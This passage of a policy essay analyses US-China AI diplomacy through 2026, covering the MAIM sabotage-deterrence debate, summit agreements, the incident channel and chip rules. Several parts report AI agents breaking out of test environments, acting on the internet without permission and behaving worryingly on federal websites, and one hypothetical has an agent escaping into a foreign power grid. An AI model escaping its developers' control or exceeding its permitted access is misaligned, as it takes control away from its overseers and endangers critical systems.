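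Multiplying these gives a probability of about 25 percent that MAIM would describe what happens. The figures are one researcher's judgment, and modest changes to them matter a lot. Raising each to 80 percent would bring the result to 51 percent. The consequences of failure also depend on which claim is false. If the first is false, there may be no confrontation at all, but if only the third is false, China attacks and the United States does not back down. By Delaney's figures, the chance of that is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 17 percent. Not every such case would end in a world war, but that is too large a risk for a plan meant to provide stability.

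The standoff would also involve countries other than the United States and China. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that a state with a weak AI industry and a large nuclear arsenal, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting its rivals' best models. The United States and China would still face that risk even if they agreed on what AI development would provoke sabotage.

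### What if there is no sudden leap?

Mazarr disputes that one country could leap ahead. On this view, superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others. Scientists will still have to test its discoveries and factories will still have to build its inventions, so there will be no single moment when one country could gain total power or the other would have a reason to attack. Bombing a rival's data centers would prevent few of the smaller, more frequent dangers Mazarr expects, such as terrorists designing a pathogen, hackers attacking a power grid, or a model causing harm on its own.

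Hendrycks and Khoja had already answered a similar argument from Wildeford and Delaney. They accept that the United States and China are only months apart but expect a recursion to turn that gap into an enormous lead. If it didn't, neither side would have much reason to attack, and MAIM would lie dormant. The record since 2023 supports Mazarr because China has stayed roughly half a year behind through several generations of models. But nobody has run a fully autonomous recursion, so the record can't rule one out.

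The two sides disagree about what to do in the meantime. Mazarr wants the United States and China to formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, to watch each other closely and to stay roughly level. Above all, Mazarr wants the United States to become hard to hurt, by hiding, dispersing and defending its AI infrastructure and preparing society to cope with disruption. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, made a similar proposal that April. It called for making the AI industry more resilient and developing defenses against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, whatever course the race takes.

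These plans and MAIM would undermine each other. If the United States followed RAND's advice while China relied on the threat of sabotage, Beijing could see new defenses around American data centers as preparation for a bid for dominance, and might attack before they were finished. Either approach might be stable if both countries followed it, but neither government has publicly committed to one.

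### A substitute for arms control or a way to reach it?

The simplest form of MAIM needs no treaty, but Hendrycks and Khoja say its more stable forms include verification and enforcement. They think governments won't let foreigners into their data centers without a strong reason, and that fear of sabotage would be one. The threat of sabotage would also help enforce an agreement, because each side could stop the other from breaking it. Delaney adds that if China were frightened enough to attack American projects, it would probably accept limits on its own projects in return for a joint slowdown.

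The Cold War gives this argument some support, since the superpowers limited their missiles only once each could destroy the other. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran adds a little more, since it followed years of sabotage and talk of air strikes. But the deal also followed severe economic sanctions, and Iran got relief from those in return.

But threats may make inspections harder to accept. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so entangled that an inspector would have to look into both civilian and military secrets. MAIM adds to the problem because each government would be showing its data centers to a rival that had said it might destroy them. Vaynman and Volpe would prefer to have a group of leading states and companies, which they call an AI cartel, enforce standards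 that make military AI systems easy to tell apart from civilian ones. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid losing markets.

Iran accepted the IAEA's strictest inspections in 2015 under pressure, then suspended cooperation with the agency in 2025 after it was bombed. This suggests that an actual attack would probably end inspections under an AI agreement. But a threat that both sides hope never to use might push the United States and China toward an agreement, particularly if they also offered each other something for signing, such as access to chips or a promise not to interfere in each other's politics.

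MIRI's essay proposes moving the line much further back, to the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centers. Rivals can count these things, and a state could act on a violation long before a recursion began. Moving the line back would also mean forgoing or delaying some of the benefits of advanced AI. MAIM would then be close to the international moratorium Yudkowsky proposed in 2023, whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data center. But Yudkowsky wanted governments to agree on the rule before anyone enforced it, whereas under the minimal form of MAIM a state could attack a project that its rival had never agreed to forgo.

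## What have the two governments done, and did the advocates influence them?

Neither government has adopted mutual sabotage as a policy or agreed to limit the models its companies may train. But US and Chinese presidents discussed AI at five meetings from November 2023 to November 2026, and lower-ranking officials discussed it at least twice. These meetings produced a shared position on nuclear weapons, a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents.

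### Biden and Xi

Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023 at an estate south of San Francisco, about a month after Kissinger and Allison had asked them to discuss AI in private. According to the White House, they affirmed that their governments should hold talks on the risks of advanced AI. They did not pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and nuclear command, although the South China Morning Post had reported that they would.

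Officials took six months to arrange those talks, which they held in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Each side described how it saw the risks. The Americans also complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about US restrictions on technology. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says the meeting was more about "setting up the table" than getting results, and notes that it led to no joint statement, project or rules. The Biden administration never held a second round.

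The presidents themselves got further in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's words. China's summary of the meeting included the same point. Neither side gave up much by making this promise, since the United States, Britain and France had already made it in 2022 and nobody had suggested that China planned to do otherwise. Neither side can check that the other is keeping it. Still, it is a small piece of arms control because it limits how rivals may use a weapon, and it is the only limit on AI that both governments have published.

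### Trump in Beijing, May 2026

AI came up again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. According to The Wire China, American media had reported three subjects for discussion: AI systems that behave unexpectedly, autonomous weapons, and misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups. Neither government confirmed the list.

Accounts of the outcome differ. Trump told reporters on the flight home that he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails". When they asked which ones, he said "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026) reported an agreement on shared guardrails. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Tsinghua's security center, CISS, mentions only an agreement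 to start a dialogue between the governments.

The Tsinghua version fits later events best. The two governments started a dialogue but have published no guardrails, and in September Trump still said he wanted none.

### What they agreed in September 2026

On the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng, China's chief trade negotiator, at the New York offices of JPMorgan Chase. The Americans proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry said afterward that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI there, as part of their regular trade consultations. The ministry evidently did not count the two governments' earlier AI talks in Geneva.

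Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the 24th, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is", and that China wanted the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The following night, the White House announced the SI Dialogue and the incident channel.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical. Both describe a dialogue for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents. But the American text calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's name for AI in general, while the Chinese text calls it AI, although the White House had said that both leaders agreed to use Trump's term. The next exchange is due "by" November in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese one.

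The two countries also agreed to speed up their work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

### An undefined channel

In *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, Stan (2026) points out that the White House did not say what would count as an incident. Berkowitz adds that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

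Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes during a test and gets into the network of a Chinese power company. For the channel to help, several things have to happen:

1. The company has to notice the break-in and tell Washington promptly.
2. American officials have to decide that it is serious enough to report.
3. Somebody in Washington has to contact a person in Beijing who has the authority to act.
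4. That person has to believe that nobody ordered the attack.

The published texts don't settle any of these steps. The second is especially awkward because warning China also reveals that an American model can break into Chinese power companies, and perhaps how. Kissinger pointed out this problem in 2021.

A Cold War agreement provides a better-defined model. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. Officials could argue about what was "unexplained", but they knew what kind of event the agreement covered. A useful AI version might begin with a short list of incidents, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control, or an agent entering the other country's power grid, banks or military networks.

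A channel also has to work during a quarrel. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China refused the Pentagon's request for a call between the two defense ministers. *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* (Prescott, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new channel may be only an understanding that Bessent and the Chinese vice premier will answer each other's calls. That would be quick to set up, but it would depend on two busy officials who might leave office and who are not AI specialists.

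On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He thought the talks would help prevent a "misunderstanding between our two systems" and said the summit in Shenzhen the following week would advance them.

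As of 5 December, there was no public sign that the SI Dialogue had held a separate session. The governments may count the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange they had promised for November. If so, they met their deadline, but probably without the technical exchange Bessent had described.

### Three accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi spoke for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Trump told NBC that both favored at least minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He told Fox News that both wanted safety rules and would work on reasonable ones, according to News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026).

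Bessent was more specific the next day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, AsiaOne reported. He called this one of the main achievements of the trip. But he described the agreement in two ways, saying first that people should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a person.

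A rule about any military decision is very different from a rule about major operations. Many warships carry guns that can find and shoot at incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would be too slow. The first rule might forbid this, while the second would allow it and would require very little of either country.

China's account is much shorter. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) devotes one sentence to Xi's remarks on AI. He said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against its security risks and keep it under human control. The article also reports that Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence, but it doesn't mention guardrails or military decisions.

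Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, since it fits Xi's usual phrase about human control and Chinese readouts often leave things out. But both governments published the promise they made in Lima about nuclear weapons, while only an American official has described this one. Until Beijing confirms it, an American who accused China of breaking it would have only Bessent's television interview as evidence.

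On the same day, Trump told the APEC gathering that the United States opposed "globalist regulation" of AI, though he said its harmful aspects needed careful management. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had said after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", and Stan reports that Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI. This position leaves room for an agreement between two countries but rules out the international agency that Kissinger and Allison hoped to reach eventually. It is also far from the worldwide mechanism that China says it wants.

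Trump and Xi also met Russian President Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen. The three agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, but made no new arms control agreement, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Leaves China After Summit Pledges Nuclear-Risk Dialogue* (2026).

### A chip rule on the day of the summit

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department announced a new restriction on China's access to advanced AI chips. It took effect the day Trump and Xi met. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, companies now need a license for advanced chips in data centers, including those outside the United States, that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

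The rule targets the chips that Chinese companies had been renting abroad. Bessent said after the summit that this remote access "has been curtailed". He also said that American laboratories' lead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said were being used in cyberattacks.

Washington was therefore asking China to help manage the dangers of AI while making AI harder for China to build. ASPI's commentators had made that complaint about the chip controls in 2023, and the new rule strengthens it. The rule could give American negotiators leverage if they offered to relax it in return for a limit on training. But Bessent described it as a matter of having the "proper chip restrictions" in place, which does not suggest that Washington is offering to relax it.

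The rule may also make an agreement harder to verify, because rented chips were probably the easiest for Washington to monitor. If Chinese companies replace them with Huawei chips at home or with smuggled ones, the United States will know less about what they are training.

### Ceremony or a modest start?

Prescott, a foreign policy official in the Biden administration, thinks the Washington summit may come to look like a "fatal blunder". Trump gathered the heads of the leading AI companies for a state dinner with Xi but did not use the occasion to negotiate. The same week, OpenAI said it had paused training of its most capable models after one broke out of its test environment and acted on the internet without permission. Other OpenAI agents had behaved in surprising or worrying ways on federal websites, among them those of the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

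The summit is hard to defend on substance. The two presidents said that AI must stay under control, but they were dining with the people who build it, one of whose companies had lost control of a model that week. But Prescott holds Trump to a standard that Biden didn't meet. Biden's officials held one round of talks in four years and did not set up a channel for incidents.

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) judges the September measures by a lower standard. She agrees that they are not arms control, because they don't restrain either country's AI, change the balance of power between them, or provide for verification or enforcement. They are confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make accidental war less likely by making rivals more transparent to each other. Washington and Moscow used many such measures, including the 1963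 hotline and the 1972 agreement that kept American and Soviet ships from harassing each other at sea. Neither limited any weapons, but both governments found them worth keeping.

This is the fairer way to judge the SI Dialogue and the channel, and by this standard they are worthwhile but unfinished. An undefined channel can't build much confidence. Lonergan's argument also doesn't resolve Prescott's main worry, that AI may cause a disaster before the two governments get beyond building confidence. A notification line for AI incidents won't make them rarer, just as the hotline did not slow the arms race.

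Events unrelated to AI could also disrupt the SI Dialogue. China suspended talks on nuclear arms control in July 2024 over US arms sales to Taiwan. The first session of the AI dialogue took place within the trade consultations, and Ng reports that the trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027. Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to maintain the truce, according to BigGo Finance, and they expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. If the truce fails, the AI talks could easily stop too.

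### The record against the 2023 essay

By December 2026 the two governments had not fully carried out any of the main recommendations in *The Path to AI Arms Control*.

| What Kissinger and Allison recommended | Status | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Companies set up groups to study the consequences of their work | Partly done | The largest developers have safety and policy teams, but no federal rule requires them to study the geopolitical effects |
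| A national commission of nonpartisan former leaders | Not done | Neither Biden nor Trump created one of this kind |
| A continuing assessment of the computing power used in training | Partly done, then dropped | In October 2023 Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations; Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
| Mandatory tests for extreme risks before release | Not done | Federal testers rely on the companies' consent |
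| A private talk between the presidents about AI | Partly done | AI came up at five meetings, but nothing public shows that either president explained how he keeps his own companies from exporting dangers |
| An advisory group of scientists, created by the two presidents | Not done | Scientists from both countries meet, but without this official role |
| A dialogue between scientists and members of national commissions | Partly done | Scientists have met since 2023, but there are no commissions for them to talk to |
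| Formal negotiations on an international framework and agency | Not done | Washington rejects global governance of AI |

The two governments have done the most on the easiest recommendation, that the presidents should talk, and the least on recommendations that would bind anyone. In the summer of 2026 the Trump administration did restrict the release of one model, Anthropic's Fable, but it quickly lifted the restrictions, and Prescott describes the approach as ad hoc.

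Kissinger and Allison also wanted the United States to put its own companies under rules before opening talks with China, or at least at the same time, so that an American president would have something to promise. Washington has built a diplomatic channel without those rules, so an American delegation to the SI Dialogue can explain how companies test their models but can't promise that they will keep doing so.

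### The unofficial talks

Private experts had discussed AI with their Chinese counterparts for years before the governments did. John Allen, a retired Marine general who then ran Brookings, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, initially led the Track II talks between Brookings and Tsinghua University. In December 2020 they published a pair of essays in the magazine *Noema* about limits on military AI, including which targets it should never attack and how people could stay in control of it. The talks outlasted the Biden administration. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) describes an October 2026 Brookings event that discussed how to make the new official dialogue practical.

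None of the five advocates is known to have led those talks. Their own contacts with China were less formal. Kissinger visited in 2023, Schmidt travelled to Shanghai, Mundie had exchanges with Tsinghua and Chinese companies, and Xi received Allison and other American academics and executives in Beijing in March 2024.

The advocates have said very little in public about what they heard in their talks, and none of them has named a Chinese official who offered to accept a limit. People in such talks usually promise not to repeat what others say, so the advocates' silence doesn't show that nothing happened.

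American AI companies also held their own talks with Chinese experts. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met them in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation firm, convened the meetings. The Chinese side included people from Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions. Participants said they had discussed the risks of AI and wanted more investment in safety research. The White House and British and Chinese officials knew about the talks.

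Scientists also began a series of meetings in October 2023. The second, in Beijing in March 2024, included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton from Canada, Stuart Russell from the United States and Andrew Yao from Tsinghua. They signed a statement of red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval. The statement was more precise than anything the two governments have agreed to since.

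People from Tsinghua University take part in nearly all of these talks. Tsinghua is one of China's leading universities and has good access to the government, so Americans have good reason to talk to people there. But several apparently independent reports that "the Chinese" take AI risk seriously may come from the same few dozen people, who may not speak for the officials who decide how fast China develops AI.

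### Did the advocates change anything?

The timing suggests that Kissinger may have influenced the two governments. He raised AI in Beijing in July 2023 and published his proposal in October, and the two presidents discussed AI in November.

But AI would very probably have been on the agenda anyway. ChatGPT had been out for a year, the American companies and Chinese experts had already met in Geneva twice, and China had signed the Bletchley Declaration two weeks before the summit. Kissinger and Allison's most distinctive idea was an advisory group of scientists answering to both presidents, and the governments did not take it up. If Biden's staff had been working from the essay, that group would have been one of the first things they proposed, because it would have cost little and committed neither government to anything.

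There is a better case for Schmidt's influence before the 2023 essay and the sabotage plan. In 2021 his commission, which Congress had created, specifically recommended human control of nuclear weapons. The United States pledged this in 2022 and China agreed in 2024, following the order the commission had recommended. But the Pentagon already held a similar view. Its head of AI at the time, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, had said in 2019 that nuclear command was the one area where he would hesitate to use AI. The commission probably helped turn a view many officers held into a diplomatic aim, but the pledge might have happened without it.

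The 2026 agreements have more obvious causes than anything the five men wrote. One is the behavior of AI itself. A channel for "incidents" is a direct response to events like the escapes of OpenAI's agents and Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026. (The escapes that OpenAI disclosed during the Washington summit came out too late to explain Bessent's proposal, which he had made the previous weekend.)

A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* argued that Beijing had become less skeptical about talks because it feared powerful American hacking tools. Even if American companies kept such tools from Chinese users, Chinese networks would still be exposed to them. China therefore has a selfish reason to agree on how to handle misuse and crises, and needed no advocate to persuade it. Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails*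 (2026) likewise described cybersecurity as central to what the two countries had in common before the May summit.

Pressure from the laboratories had a mixed effect at best. Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, eight days before the New York talks ended, and other prominent people in technology and politics wanted tougher rules, but Trump refused. After Xi left, he told reporters that people who wanted to put brakes on AI were trying to "stop our progress" and that he would rather not "integrate" with China while the United States was ahead, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). The companies did not get the policy they asked for, but their warnings may have made it easier for Bessent to get the channel approved, since the channel let the administration respond without slowing anyone down.

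Trade bargaining explains the form of the agreement better than its content. Bessent was already negotiating regularly with He Lifeng, and AI became another item in those talks. China's commerce ministry announced the first session, and the White House listed the result alongside tariffs and farm goods. None of the advocates had proposed conducting AI diplomacy through trade talks. Kissinger wanted presidents and scientists to lead it, and Mundie wanted separate groups for technology, law and diplomacy. George Chen, a consultant in Shenzhen for the summit, told Ng that the two sides might prefer to start with farm trade because AI and chips were so contentious. An AI agreement that required almost nothing could still fit into such a deal.

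Of the five, Mundie has the best claim to have influenced the 2026 talks, though it isn't a strong one. He made his narrower appeal for a pact against small groups with hacking tools in the same month that misuse by non-state groups was reportedly on the agenda in Beijing. But Anthropic and OpenAI had already made that danger public, so officials did not need Mundie to point it out. His trust adjudicator does not appear in any of the announcements.

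Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods sounds a little like Musk's idea of having rival companies test each other's models, but governments can compare methods without handing over a model. The Carnegie Endowment had also recommended talks on testing. Neither government's account of the talks mentions sabotage, which was part of the 2025 plan by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. They also wanted rivals to tell each other what would provoke them, and an incident channel could be used for that. Schmidt's 2022 essay had already called for this, and most people who had studied the Cold War wanted it too.

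The advocates may also have helped to make it respectable to discuss AI's dangers with China, though this effect is harder to trace. By 2026 a president who called fears about AI a hoax could agree to such talks, and few people in Washington seem to have thought it strange to hold them with a rival. Kissinger's reputation as a hard-headed strategist and Schmidt's as a man who wanted America to win probably contributed to this change. The companies, the scientists and the Brookings group contributed too, and the AI incidents of 2026 probably had a larger effect than any of them.
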